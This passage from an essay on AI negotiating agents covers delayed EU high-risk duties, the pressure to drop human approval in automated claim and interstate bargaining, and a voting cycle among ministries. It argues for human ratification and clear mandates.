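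The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### Speed, competition and divided governments

Human approval can be too slow. An insurer's agent might make an offer that expires in ten minutes, while the cyclist is in surgery. She can avoid much of this problem by authorising a settlement range in advance, as she could with a lawyer. In a crisis between states, however, slowness can be an advantage. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* notes that leaders often need to slow events down so that calmer judgment can prevail, and GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines also suggests that slowness can help.

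Competition is a harder problem, because if one side can negotiate thousands of claims at once, the other has a strong incentive to drop human checks to keep up. *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, a trade article from Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that the startup Mighty launched an agent in January 2026 to negotiate injury claims against insurers' AI. Automated settlement is older. The article credits one service, Cybersettle, with about 200,000 claims worth $1.4 billion since the late 1990s, an average of $7,000 each. Pozniak and Sania see the same danger in competition between states, where each government's decision to move faster can be rational even though it makes all of them less safe.

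A government that gives up automated commitments unilaterally may therefore put itself at a disadvantage. Requiring ratification on both sides seems better. If both sides know that no agreement binds either of them until a person confirms it, neither gains much from a negotiator that can commit in seconds. Threats need no ratification, so governments would have to restrict them separately.

The most basic objection is that a government may not have one set of preferences for an agent to pursue. For example, three ministries might each rank three draft treaties differently.

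| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | A | B | C |
| Defence | B | C | A |
| Environment | C | A | B |

Two of the three ministries prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting gives no overall ranking, so the result depends on which pair they vote on first. An agent that weighted the ministries' scores and added them up would be making a political decision without authorisation. Pozniak and Sania argue that systems used in foreign policy should show such conflicts to decision-makers instead of hiding them in a single answer.

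Consulting "the government" helps the agent only if its mandate specifies who answers for the government. The mandate should name one office that can change the agent's instructions during the talks and a separate body that ratifies the result. If the trade ministry could do both, it could change the agent's goal and approve the treaty before the environment ministry had seen it.
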